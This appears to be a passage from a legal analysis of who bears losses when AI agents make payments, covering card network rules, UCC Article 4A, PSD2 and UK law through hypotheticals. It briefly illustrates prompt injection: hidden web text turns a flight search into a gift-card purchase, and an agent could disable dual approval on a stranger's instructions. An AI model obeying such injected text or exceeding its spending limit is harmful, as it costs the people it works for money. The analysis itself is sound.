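The card networks' private rules apply alongside the statute and can shift the loss to the merchant through a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first. The issuer can then pass the loss to the acquirer (the merchant's bank), which can pass it to the merchant, unless the merchant produces enough evidence that the cardholder authorized the payment. The networks also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized transactions, subject to conditions, so many cardholders don't pay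 even the $50 the statute allows.

The issuer has to put each dispute in a category, which determines what evidence is useful. Visa has one category for fraud in purchases made without presenting a card (reason code 10.4) and another for goods or services that were not as described (13.3). For fraud claims, the payments company RapidCents lists account logins and IP addresses that connect the purchase to the cardholder or to earlier undisputed purchases. Visa tightened one version of this process in October 2026. RapidCents warns merchants that a device's identification number and its "fingerprint," a profile of its settings, may no longer count as two separate matches.

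Almost all of this evidence is about authentication. In variant B, the merchant could prove that the order came from Dana's account, but Dana doesn't dispute that. Even in variant A, the evidence is weaker than usual, because the purchase may come from the provider's computers instead of Dana's. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes signs of an agent at checkout, such as a data center's internet address and no typing rhythm. If thousands of customers share the same addresses, an address that matches Dana's last purchase hardly shows that she made this one.

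FBT Gibbons also points out that the networks sort card payments into those the cardholder takes part in and those the merchant initiates later with the cardholder's prior permission. If an agent waits for a price to fall and then buys from a shop the cardholder has never visited, the payment fits neither group, because she isn't taking part and has never given that shop permission.

TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* found no reason code for AI agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no place in the dispute file for the user's instruction or the agent's interpretation of it. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, says existing rules handle fraud reasonably well but don't settle who pays when a user complains that an agent misunderstood them. Without a signed record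 of what the shopper authorized, she says, the outcome of such a dispute is a matter of chance, and issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

That tendency could help Dana in variant B, where the statute probably does not. Her issuer may refund the $740 because the airline can't show what she permitted, even though a court would not require that proof. The airline may also choose not to contest the dispute, because Visa monitors merchants for excessive disputes, as Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells chargeback services, notes. A US merchant usually reaches Visa's threshold when it has 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they amount to 1.5% of its relevant transactions.

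### Visa's rules for agent providers

Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, report. In the rulebook of 24 October 2026 the provisions are in section 4.1.23. According to Chargeflow, they include the following:

- **Consent (4.1.23.3):** The provider must get the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before it stores her card or acts on her payment instructions.
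- **Expiry (4.1.23.3):** Her instructions must have an expiration date.
- **Limits (4.1.23.4):** The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has defined.
- **Confirmation (4.1.23.8):** An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the processing date.
- **Responsibility (4.1.23.10):** The cardholder is responsible for any actions the provider takes.

The section also covers consent to repeated purchases, and Visa may disqualify a provider. It creates no separate procedure for disputes.

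The rules on consent and expiry would make it easier to prove what Dana allowed. If her instruction expired on Friday and the agent bought a ticket on Sunday, the agent had no actual authority. But a merchant that never sees the expiry date can still claim that the agent appeared to have authority.

The confirmation is less useful. TinyFish observes that Visa's rules preserve a record of what the agent bought but not why it chose it. The provider may also delete the confirmation too soon. If Dana's purchase appears on a statement 30 days later, she has another 60 days to report a billing error, and the issuer has up to 90 more to resolve it. The dispute could still be open 180 days after the purchase, two months after the provider was allowed to delete the confirmation.

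Merchants are most likely to quote the rule on responsibility. According to TinyFish, it makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." On that wording alone, Dana would lose in variants A, B and C, because a purchase she initiated is not one that another person made without authority.

### What a network rule can change

Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions that take part in its system, and it refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to their issuers. Dana has no agreement with Visa under those rules, so the rule on responsibility can bind her only if another contract, such as her card agreement or the provider's terms, includes it.

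Even then, her issuer could not use the rule to charge her more than the statute allows. Section 1643(d) limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to what the section provides, and section 1643(c) lets an agreement with the issuer reduce that liability but not increase it. So if the thief's purchase in variant A or the gift card in variant C is unauthorized under the Act, it remains unauthorized even if a rulebook calls it Dana's act. The rule also can't take away her right to report a billing error in variant D. In variant B, the rule mostly repeats what *Martin* and *Towers* already imply.

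The terms could still affect a case indirectly. If Dana accepted a clear statement that she would be responsible for everything the agent bought, the issuer could offer that as evidence that she gave the agent wide authority. The evidence would be weak if she also set a $500 limit, and it would not show that she gave a thief permission.

A network has more freedom to change protections it provides voluntarily. Visa can decide which purchases its zero-liability promise covers and which chargebacks an issuer may win. If it treated every agent purchase as the cardholder's own, issuers could find it harder to pass losses from disputed agent purchases to merchants. Issuers would still owe cardholders whatever the statute requires, and might have to bear that cost themselves. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* notes that, for now, a cardholder who denies an agent's purchase goes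 through the ordinary dispute category.

The rules can also help Dana against the provider. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register, authenticate the user's instruction and enforce controls that reflect the instruction's scope. A provider whose agent paid $740 against a $500 limit may have broken the last requirement. Dana probably can't sue to enforce Visa's rules, but she could cite them to show what a careful provider would have done. Goodwin adds that complying with the rules protects a provider from network fines but not from its customers' claims.

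### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's requirements are less specific about who pays. In April 2026, FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents and that the company was regulating them through its products instead. One of these products, Agent Pay, lets registered agents pay with tokens. Chargeflow reports that Mastercard's published principles call for clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but do not address liability or disputes. In September, Mastercard began testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment. An issuer could use the score to identify payments that probably involved software, but not to determine what the user asked the software to buy.

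Dana's dispute over a Mastercard purchase would therefore follow the ordinary chargeback rules, which have no provision like Visa's on responsibility. Her rights under the Truth in Lending Act would be the same with either card.

American Express took the opposite approach from Visa in April, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which Suresh describes as a commitment to back purchases that registered agents make for card members. Depending on its terms, it might cover the $740 ticket that the statute leaves Dana to pay for. Suresh points out that it doesn't settle how much the merchant loses when the complaint is about the agent's behavior rather than fraud.

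## Business payments and agreed security procedures

Regulation E protects only consumers. A firm whose AI agent sends money from its bank account has to rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted in nearly the same form, according to Goodwin. Article 4A governs business transfers and consumers' wire transfers.

Under Article 4A, a bank that sends money on an order its customer did not authorize normally has to refund it with interest. The bank can escape this in two ways, and the customer has an answer to the second, so a court may have to work through three questions:

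1. Did the customer authorize the order, or does agency law bind it to the order anyway (section 4A-202(a))? If so, the customer bears the loss.
2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and did the bank follow it in good faith (4A-202(b) and (c))? If not, the bank bears the loss.
3. If so, can the customer prove that the order did not come from a person it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got access or information through it (4A-203)? If it can, the loss returns to the bank.

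To answer the second question, a bank proves that it followed a procedure instead of proving what a human wanted. New York's version of section 4A-202, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2026), makes an order that passes this test "effective as the order of the customer, whether or not authorized." The bank has to show what its own systems and employees did, and it usually has the records. It doesn't have to find out who sent the order or what the agent's instructions were.

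The parties can choose the procedure but can't contract out of the test. A clause like Wells Fargo's, which treats anything an AI agent does as the customer's own act, therefore could not by itself bind a firm to an unauthorized order. A bank might still offer the clause as evidence that the firm gave its agent wide authority.

### A forged invoice

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The bank requires a password and a one-time code from a security token, and the manufacturer gives the agent both. A forger emails an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's except for the account number, and the agent sends him $80,000.

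If the firm told the agent to pay suppliers' invoices as they arrived, the bank probably wins on the first question. A human clerk with those instructions has actual authority to pay an invoice he reasonably believes is genuine, even if a forger deceived him. If a court instead treats the agent as the firm's instrument, the firm sent the order itself. Either way, the firm authorized the payment, so the quality of the bank's security doesn't matter.

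The firm also could not easily argue that the bank should have noticed the fraud. In August 2025, a federal appeals court found in *In re Estate of Cook* that an elderly customer's banks had no contractual obligation to stop his wires. One of the banks knew about the potential fraud and let him keep sending money, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Fraudulent Concerns for Elderly Customer Do Not Require Banks to Halt Wire*.

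The firm has a stronger case if it told the agent to get a manager's approval for any payment over $50,000, because the agent then had no actual authority to send $80,000. The manufacturer's bank could argue that handing over the token created apparent authority. But Article 4A's drafters thought agency law would seldom help banks, because a bank acts on a message on a screen and usually can't tell who sent it. The bank could also argue that the agent is only a tool, in which case the firm exceeded its own limit.

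If those arguments fail, the court turns to the security procedure, and the $50,000 limit then helps the firm only if the firm had also given it to the bank. Section 4A-202 requires a bank to obey a customer's recorded instructions restricting which orders it accepts, provided they don't violate the parties' agreement and the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on them. A firm can therefore make a private limit binding on the bank by sending it to the bank, which Dana could not do with her airline.

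### What makes a procedure commercially reasonable

A security procedure is a method that the bank and customer agree to use to verify that a payment order is the customer's, or to detect errors in it. A judge decides whether the procedure is commercially reasonable, which doesn't mean it has to be the best available. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

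In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, a 2012 First Circuit case, thieves took $588,851 from a Maine construction company's account over several days in May 2009. The bank blocked or recovered part of it, leaving Patco $345,444 short. The thieves had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions. The bank's software compared each payment with the company's habits, and Patco's usual payments got risk scores between 10 and 214 out of 1,000. The first theft scored 790, but nobody at the bank was looking at the scores.

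A high score was supposed to trigger the security questions, but the bank had set its system to ask them for every payment over $1. Suspicious payments therefore got no extra check, and keystroke-logging malware had many more chances to capture the answers. The court held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It left open what duties a customer has in such a case, and the bank settled for the loss plus interest before the trial court could decide that, according to JD Supra.

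The customer lost in the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). An employee of Choice, which holds buyers' money until real estate sales close, fell for a phishing email. A virus gave a thief her password and let him imitate her computer, and in March 2010 he wired $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered "dual control," which requires a second employee to approve each payment from a separate login, but Choice declined it in a signed waiver. In November 2009, after asking whether the bank could limit foreign wires, Choice declined dual control again because one employee was often alone in the office.

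The court counted dual control in the bank's favor even though Choice never used it. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure, and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one, bears the risk that the weaker one fails. Choice also argued that its question about foreign wires was an instruction the bank had disobeyed. The judges disagreed because Choice had only asked whether the bank could do it and then dropped the matter.

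A password and token give less protection when an AI agent holds both. Federal guidance that both courts relied on recommends combining different kinds of proof, such as something the user knows and something she has. A thief who steals an employee's password still lacks her token, but anyone who takes control of the agent gets both. Whether this makes the procedure unreasonable for the manufacturer depends partly on what the bank knew, because the statute looks at the customer's circumstances "known to the bank." A firm that never mentioned its agent will struggle to argue that the bank should have planned for it, though the argument is stronger if the bank invites customers to connect AI agents.

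Dual control has a similar weakness. The Eighth Circuit valued it because two employees of one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. But if the manufacturer uses two copies of the same model as its approvers and one approves a fraudulent invoice, the other probably will too. The manufacturer would find it hard to blame the bank for that.

### Good faith when the procedure worked

A bank can follow a reasonable security procedure and still lose in court. In *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank* (Eastern District of Michigan, 2011), the controller of a metal fabricating company clicked a link in a phishing email and entered his login details and the code from his token. Over the next six and a half hours, a thief ordered more than 90 wire transfers totaling $1.9 million, many of them to Russia and Estonia. Comerica recovered all but $561,399.

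Part of the money the thief transferred came from a $5 million overdraft on an account that usually had a zero balance. JPMorgan Chase warned Comerica at about 11:30 a.m., and Comerica disabled the company's logins within an hour. But that did not end sessions already open, so the thief kept ordering transfers until an employee disconnected him at 2:05 p.m.

The judge found that Comerica had followed an agreed and commercially reasonable procedure. The bank also had to prove good faith, which means honesty and "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing." Nobody doubted that its employees were honest, but Comerica offered no adequate evidence of how a bank should respond to such an attack, and its expert had no experience with online wire fraud. Experi-Metal's evidence was also incomplete because its expert couldn't show that comparable banks were already screening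 for fraud in January 2009. The judge wrote that the burden of proof decided the case.

The Eighth Circuit later took a narrower view in *Choice Escrow*. It held that good faith concerns the steps a bank leaves to its employees' discretion, so a court has less to examine when the procedure is automated. The court didn't expect a bank with 400,000 customers to notice that the memo on the $440,000 wire, "invoice:equipment," was odd for a company that handles real estate closings. It contrasted the payment with the $5 million overdraft in *Experi-Metal*.

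On either view, one $80,000 payment from a manufacturer that regularly pays invoices of that size would probably not cast doubt on the bank's good faith, but a burst of payments might. However, an AI agent could legitimately pay 90 bills in a few minutes, so the speed that exposed the theft from Experi-Metal may be a weaker warning sign for a firm that uses an agent.

### Later rulings on agreed procedures

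In *Rodriguez v. Branch Banking & Trust Company* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that a bank can't use its contract to shorten the statute's one-year period for demanding a refund. A Venezuelan family and its companies had lost more than $850,000, which they blamed on a bank employee and an accomplice who impersonated them. The bank argued that they had missed the contract's 30-day deadline for complaining. A customer who takes more than 90 days to report an unauthorized order may lose interest on the refund, but not the refund itself. This could matter to a firm whose agent also reconciles its accounts, because months might pass before a human notices an unauthorized payment.

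The judges left the trial court to decide whether the bank's procedure was reasonable. They told it to identify which measures the parties had agreed on, and to ask whether those were reasonable for these customers in particular.

Hegira Health lost its suit in July 2026 because of that limit to agreed measures, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026). A person posing as a bank fraud officer obtained Hegira's login and administrative access. Someone then switched its account from dual to single approval, and about $2.09 million left the account in 14 wires. Hegira complained that the bank's fraud software should have stopped the wires, but the judge dismissed the case because Hegira did not allege that the parties had agreed to use that software as a security procedure.

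The reported reasoning is hard to reconcile with the order of the questions. If the parties agreed on no procedure, the bank has no defense under 4A-202(b) and should owe a refund for an unauthorized order. In *Chavez v. Mercantil*, the Eleventh Circuit held that the procedure the parties had agreed on did not meet the statutory definition, so the bank could not use this defense. The facts of Hegira's case are still a warning to firms that use AI agents, because an agent with administrative access could switch off dual approval itself if it followed instructions in a stranger's text.

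### Is an AI agent someone the firm entrusted?

Even if the manufacturer's bank proves both reasonableness and good faith, the firm can recover under section 4A-203 by proving that nobody in two groups caused the order, directly or indirectly. The first group is anyone the firm ever entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure. The second is anyone who gained access to its payment equipment, or who obtained from a source the firm controlled information that helped them breach the procedure. It makes no difference whether the firm was at fault. Experi-Metal failed this test because its controller gave the thief the codes. The rule mainly helps customers whose losses begin at the bank, for example when a bank employee leaks their credentials.

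The Code, like Regulation E, uses "person" for human beings and organizations. The New York text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* (2025), mentions software only as an example of "information" that somebody might obtain. The manufacturer can therefore argue that it did not entrust its payments to any person, and that the forger never had its password or token.

This argument will probably fail. If an agent provider runs the software, the provider is a company that the firm entrusted with payments. If the firm runs the software, an employee with payment duties presumably gave it the token, and an indirect cause is enough. The forger may also count as someone who gained access to the firm's payment equipment, since he got the agent to use it for him. The drafters wanted customers to supervise their employees and protect their credentials, and a firm has at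 least as much control over whether to give software a token as it has over either of those. None of the three leading cases had to decide the point.

The firm also has the burden of proof here, so it needs to preserve evidence. Patco had its computers scanned for malicious software before anyone made a forensic copy, and the scan deleted the file needed to determine what the software had captured. A firm could lose evidence in the same way if it resets its agent after a bad payment without first saving the logs and the invoice.

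### Erroneous payment orders

The manufacturer might instead argue that the payment was a mistake. Section 4A-205 covers orders that name a beneficiary the sender didn't intend, state too large an amount, or duplicate an earlier order. It relieves the sender only if the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the sender followed it, and the bank would have caught the error if it had followed the procedure too.

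A password and token don't meet this requirement, because they help verify who sent the order, not whether the account belongs to the supplier. The firm would have a better claim if the bank had agreed to check every account number against a list of approved suppliers and then failed to do so. The bank could reply that the order named the account the agent meant to pay, but the sender is the firm, which intended to pay its supplier.

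The section fits a misread invoice better. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* lists overpaying a vendor because of misread invoice data among the risks of AI agents. If the agent had read a genuine $8,000 bill as $80,000, and the bank had skipped an agreed check on amounts, the firm would owe only $8,000. If no such check had been agreed, the firm would have to ask the supplier to return the other $72,000.

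### The bank that received the money

To recover the $80,000, the manufacturer may sue the bank where the forger had his account. Studco, a building products company, tried this after scammers tricked it into sending payments meant for a supplier to a credit union account. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account, and the trial court awarded Studco $558,868.71. The Fourth Circuit (2025) reversed the judgment because Studco had not shown that the credit union actually knew of the mismatch. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that October, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

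An Illinois appeals court was more receptive to a negligence claim in February 2026. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Martin v. Fifth Third Bank, National Association* (2026) describes the case of a woman who paid a real invoice that a hacker had altered to redirect her money. She alleged that the same person had repeatedly used accounts at the bank to defraud people and that the bank did nothing to prevent it. The court let her suit proceed, and the American Bankers Association has asked the state's supreme court to reverse the ruling. If the ruling stands, the manufacturer would have a better chance in Illinois, provided it could show that the bank had similar warnings about the forger.

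## Payment consent and proof in the EU and the UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which member states have written into national law, covers debit cards, credit cards and bank transfers in a single set of rules. The American debit card rules can make Dana pay because she gave someone access to her card, while under PSD2 the main question is whether she consented to the payment. Consumers can't waive PSD2's protections, but a business can agree with its bank to drop some of them, including the rules on the burden of proof and the payer's liability.

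### Consent in the agreed form

Under article 64, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed on with her bank, such as entering a PIN in a shop or approving the payment in the bank's app. She can consent to one payment or to a series. She can also consent through the payee or a payment initiation service, a licensed company that sends payment orders to banks on customers' behalf. If she withdraws her consent to a series, any later payment in it is unauthorized.

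Suppose Dana's agent enters her card number at an airline's checkout and her bank pays without contacting her. The bank may see consent in the form it agreed to, even though Dana consented only to a flight under $500. Article 64 has no exception for people the consumer gave her card to, and it doesn't mention apparent authority.

The bank can argue that people often consent through agents, so national agency law must determine when an agent's consent binds the customer. Dana can answer that the EU wanted uniform rules on who bears these losses, which is hard to achieve if each country's agency law decides. The EU's Court of Justice gave her some support in 2021, when it held that a customer who misses the directive's deadline for reporting a payment can't sue her bank under other national liability rules. But that case was about deadlines, and the directive doesn't specify whether an agent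 who exceeds his instructions can still give consent.

### The bank's burden and the refund

If a customer denies that she authorized a payment, article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical fault affected it. But the bank's record that someone used the card or login is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence to show fraud or gross negligence.

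The words "not necessarily" leave national judges some discretion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that a judge may infer authorization from the correct use of an online banking system, but only if the system was practically unbeatable and worked properly at the time. That inference helps establish who gave the instruction, but it is much less useful when everyone agrees that Dana's own agent used her credentials and the dispute is over what she told it to buy.

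Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the payment.

Under article 74, a customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument. She owes nothing if she couldn't have noticed the loss or theft before the payment. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to follow the terms of use, protect her credentials or report a theft. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, however, she pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently,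 even if she was careless.

### Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking

Strong customer authentication combines at least two independent elements from different categories: something the user knows, has, or is. A password and a phone would qualify, as would a phone and a fingerprint. Article 97 requires this check when a payer starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies.

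For online payments, the check must also include dynamic linking, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee. The bank shows the payer the amount and payee, then generates a code that is valid only for that combination. A thief who intercepts a code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 to himself.

Dynamic linking thus produces good evidence that the payer approved a specific payment. If Dana's banking app showed her $740 and the airline's name and she pressed "approve," she would struggle to deny that she consented to the payment, whatever she had told her agent earlier. The record of her approval would help the bank less in a dispute over what she bought, since the screen doesn't have to show the flight times.

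The same feature makes dynamic linking a poor fit for an agent that picks the payee later. Suppose Dana gives her instruction on Monday and the agent finds a flight on Thursday. The bank can't generate a code on Monday because there is no airline or price yet. It can on Thursday, but Dana has to approve the payment on her phone, so the agent can't buy the ticket while she is asleep or on a plane.

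The agent could complete the check for Dana if it had her banking password and could read the messages containing her codes. The bank would then record a successful authentication that shows little about what Dana wanted. The UK's version of the technical standards, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020), describes authentication as ensuring that the payer is the legitimate user "and therefore is giving consent." That inference is reasonable only when the payer enters the code herself.

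### Exemptions and merchant-initiated payments

The EU's technical standards let payment companies skip the check in some cases, four of which could matter for an AI agent:

- online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last full check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank applies
- repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, after a full check when the payer sets up the series
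- payments to a payee on a list of trusted payees that the payer has created through her bank
- online payments of up to €500 that look low-risk, if the payment company's fraud rate is low enough (at most 0.01% of card payments by value for the top band)

An agent that reorders printer ink could often use the first or third exemption. The $480 flight might qualify as a low-risk payment, but the $740 ticket is too expensive for that and would qualify only if the airline were already on Dana's list. Even when an exemption is available, the bank can insist on the full check, and it has good reason to, because if it skips the check it can no longer argue that a careless customer should bear the loss.

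Another possibility is for the merchant to initiate the payment. The customer passes the full check once, when she gives the merchant a mandate to charge her, and the merchant can then take later payments without her, as gyms and streaming services do. But Dana has no mandate with an airline her agent hasn't chosen yet. And an agent that fills in a checkout page is acting for the buyer, so the merchant didn't initiate the payment.

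The agent provider could avoid this problem by charging Dana and then paying the airline. She would give one mandate to one payee, which fits the rules much better. However, a company that handles money between buyers and sellers may need a payment license. PSD2 exempts a commercial agent who negotiates or concludes purchases for only one side, so a provider that also works for the airlines would struggle to rely on that exemption.

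This arrangement would also give Dana eight weeks to request a refund under article 76. That article lets a payer recover an authorized payment that the payee initiated if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A $740 charge under a mandate with a $500 limit looks like a strong case. At an ordinary checkout, the bank would answer that the order specified the exact amount, $740.

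For bank transfers, the provider could become a licensed payment initiation service. Dana's bank would still have to refund her first if the transfer was unauthorized, but could then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. The provider would have to prove that its part of the process worked properly, which makes sense because it has Dana's instruction and the bank doesn't. But she would normally still have to approve each transfer, and the directive forbids an initiation service from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment, which assumes that the customer has already chosen them.

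### Is it gross negligence to give an agent one's credentials?

PSD2's preamble describes gross negligence as more than ordinary negligence, involving "a significant degree of carelessness." It gives the example of keeping a PIN next to the card where others can easily find it. National law determines what else counts as gross negligence.

A bank could say that Dana did much the same if she gave an agent both her banking password and access to her one-time codes, since one successful attack on the agent would give a thief everything needed. If the provider warned her about prompt injection, she also knew of the risk. Article 74 also covers intentional failures, so even if she wasn't careless, the bank could argue that she failed on purpose by knowingly breaking a rule against sharing her password.

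Dana can point out that large, well-known companies sell their agents for exactly this use, and that her conduct is hard to call significantly careless when so many ordinary customers do the same on those companies' instructions. The directive also requires a bank's terms of use to be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and it gives customers the right to use licensed payment initiation services, so a term that forbids all outside help may not be enforceable. Dana is also liable only for losses that her failure caused, so if her agent overspends without anyone stealing anything, the bank can't easily blame a lapse in secrecy.

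The answer probably depends on what she gave the agent. People have stored cards with shops and digital wallets for years, and a wallet that hides the card number from the agent is safer than typing the number into a website. Giving an unlicensed agent a banking password and control over the second authentication element is much riskier, and a court could well find gross negligence if a thief then used them.

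### Dana's flight under PSD2

In variant A, a thief logs in to Dana's account with the agent provider. She never consented to the payment, so her bank must refund her. A weak password for that account usually doesn't affect the refund, because her duty to protect credentials covers only those that a payment company issued to her. Her carelessness also doesn't matter if the bank skipped the full check. Her position is worse only if the agent held everything needed to pass that check, because the bank can then argue that she was grossly negligent to give it so much.

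The result in variant B, the $740 ticket, depends on how the payment was approved. If Dana approved the amount in her banking app, she loses. If the bank paid without asking her, she has a better case than she would with an American debit card, because the bank has to show that she consented, and giving the provider her card doesn't prove that by itself. The bank's best argument is apparent authority under national law. If the agent passed the full check with her credentials, the bank can also argue gross negligence, but it still has to explain how her $500 limit amounts to consent to $740.

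As in the United States, a refund from the bank doesn't release her from any contract with the airline.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but as of 2 November the European Parliament still had to give it a second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The chair of Parliament's economic committee has said she would recommend accepting it without changes.

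Reports differ slightly on when the regulation will apply. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* gives 21 months after it enters into force, or 27 months for the rules on checking a payee's name. The Italian newswire Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the rules will phase in between 18 and 21 months after publication. Either way, Dana would probably have to rely on PSD2 until at least the second half of 2028.

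The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the negotiators' compromise text of April 2026, which keeps consent as the test of whether a payment is authorized. Its article 49 adds that a payment is not authorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent, for example with credentials obtained by fraud. The word "modified" could help Dana in variant C, where a stranger's hidden text on a web page turned a search for flights into the purchase of a gift card. A bank might reply that the stranger changed the agent's plan rather than an existing payment, in which case Dana would do better to argue that the stranger "initiated" the payment.

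The same words could apply in variant B if a court saw the agent provider as a third party that acted without her consent, but not if it saw the agent as her tool.

The preamble states that a record of strong customer authentication isn't necessarily sufficient proof of authorization either. It also acknowledges that fraud is making authorized and unauthorized payments harder to distinguish, since fraudsters can take control of the whole consent and authentication process. In response, the negotiators provided a refund for consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but not for everyone who authorizes a payment because of fraud. They thought a general refund would cost too much and might make customers less careful.

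A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence will get more time, up to 15 business days, to investigate before it must refund the customer or explain its refusal with evidence. Before it concludes that she was at fault, it must invite her to provide evidence and consider it. It can't count missing records against her if she couldn't reasonably be expected to have them. The preamble gives voice recordings as an example, and an agent provider's internal logs seem to fit too.

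The text keeps PSD2's description of gross negligence but lists circumstances to consider, such as how sophisticated the fraud was and whether the customer had fallen for the same trick before or ignored specific warnings from the bank. It also encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines. A general warning about AI agents in a bank's terms would presumably count for less than a message about a particular payment. Like PSD2, the preamble treats any contract term that increases a consumer's burden of proof as void. A European bank would therefore have trouble copying Wells Fargo's clause, which treats whatever an AI agent does as the customer's own act.

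Spending limits may be the most useful change for Dana. Under article 51, banks must let customers set a maximum for each payment instrument, either per payment or over a period such as a week, and must refuse a payment that exceeds it. If she raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has changed or switched off the delay. She could keep one card for her agent and set the card's limit at $500. The bank would then have to reject the payment for the $740 ticket, even without knowing what she had instructed the agent to do.

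### The United Kingdom

The UK implemented PSD2 before it left the EU, in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, and has kept most of the same rules. Regulation 67 requires consent in the agreed form and procedure. Regulation 75 puts the burden on the bank, and a record that someone used a payment instrument is again not necessarily enough. Under *PART 1 Introductory provisions* (2024) of those regulations, "authentication" covers checks on a user's identity or on the use of a payment instrument, not on what she agreed to buy. (The regulations also define an "agent," but mean a person who acts for a payment company, not for a customer.)

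Regulation 77 limits the customer's share of an unauthorized payment to £35, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent, in which case she bears all of it. It differs from the EU rules in two ways. First, it protects a customer whose bank didn't use strong authentication only where the law required the bank to use it, so a bank that relied on an exemption can still argue gross negligence. Second, unless she acted fraudulently, the customer owes nothing if someone used the payment instrument for a distance contract, which covers most things consumers buy online. The exceptions include financial services and package travel, but don't seem to include plain airline tickets.

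In variant A, then, Dana should get all her money back in the UK even if she was grossly negligent. In variant B she would have the same protection if the payment was unauthorized, so the dispute would be about whether she consented. Her bank would argue that she gave her agent apparent authority. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against banks and is free for consumers, has sometimes used that reasoning when a customer let a relative use her card and the relative spent too much.

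If she paid by credit card, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 replaces some of these rules. Section 83 protects her from losses caused by another person who was not acting, "or to be treated as acting," as her agent. That wording seems to allow for apparent authority, as the American credit card rule does.

### Instructions from an agent after *Philipp v. Barclays*

In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She sued the bank, arguing that it should have stopped payments that looked suspicious. Earlier cases had required a bank to hold back a payment when it had reason to think the person ordering it was defrauding the customer.

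The UK Supreme Court rejected her main argument in July 2023, in *Philipp v. Barclays Bank UK*. Lord Leggatt explained that the earlier cases were about agents, typically a company director who orders a payment from the company's account for his own benefit. The director has no actual authority to defraud the company. He may have apparent authority, but a bank that has reason to be suspicious can't rely on it and must check with the company before paying. Philipp had given the instructions herself, so her authority was not in doubt and the bank's duty was to carry them out promptly. The court let her continue only with an alternative claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

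Under the decision, the bank's duty depends on how a court classifies an AI agent that sends transfers from Dana's account. If the court treats the software as her tool, the instruction is her own, and the bank generally has no common-law duty to question it. If the court treats the software like a human agent, the bank must check when it has reason to doubt the agent's authority. That duty could apply if an agent manipulated by a stranger suddenly starts sending money to unfamiliar accounts. Leggatt was discussing dishonest agents, and tricked software isn't dishonest, but a court could extend his reasoning because it rests on the agent's lack of authority.

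In Variant B, the bank has no reason to be suspicious, because a $740 payment to an airline is ordinary. If Dana's agent had ordered it as a bank transfer, *Philipp* would help the bank on either view. But the Supreme Court did not decide what counts as consent under regulation 67, and a bank that wins on its common-law duties may still owe a refund under the regulations.

### The Treasury's consultation

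HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published on 14 July 2026, acknowledges that the UK's 2017 payment regulations predate AI agents and "may not fully facilitate" their use. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the rules need to adapt, for example on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments. It does not propose who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

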